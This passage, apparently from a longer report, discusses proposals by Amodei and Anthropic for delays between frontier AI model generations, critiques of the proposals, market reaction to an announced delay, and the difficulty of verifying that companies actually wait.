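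Amodei wants legislation to do the same for longer delays, with governments blocking the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety has improved accordingly. Anthropic also wants every leading American developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If all of them waited, none would lose ground to another, but they could still lose ground to developers abroad. With a model that doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set them back 45 days per generation, so four generations would use up a six-month lead.

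The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic adds to the pressure it complains about. It tries to stay ahead so that rivals will copy its safety practices, but this also gives them a reason to go faster. He notes that Amodei himself accepts that a company can set an example from second place. If so, a developer has less reason to treat losing its lead as a disaster, though it would still lose revenue and perhaps staff.

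Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that a major index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The article also argues that outsiders cannot confirm the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. It says the company probably did postpone something, since Anthropic had told investors in October of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

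Under any agreement to slow down, a company that can't see whether its rivals are waiting has good reason to suspect that they aren't, and to cut its own wait short. Evaluators with the kind of access METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's internal data could help by comparing the planned start of a training run with the actual one.
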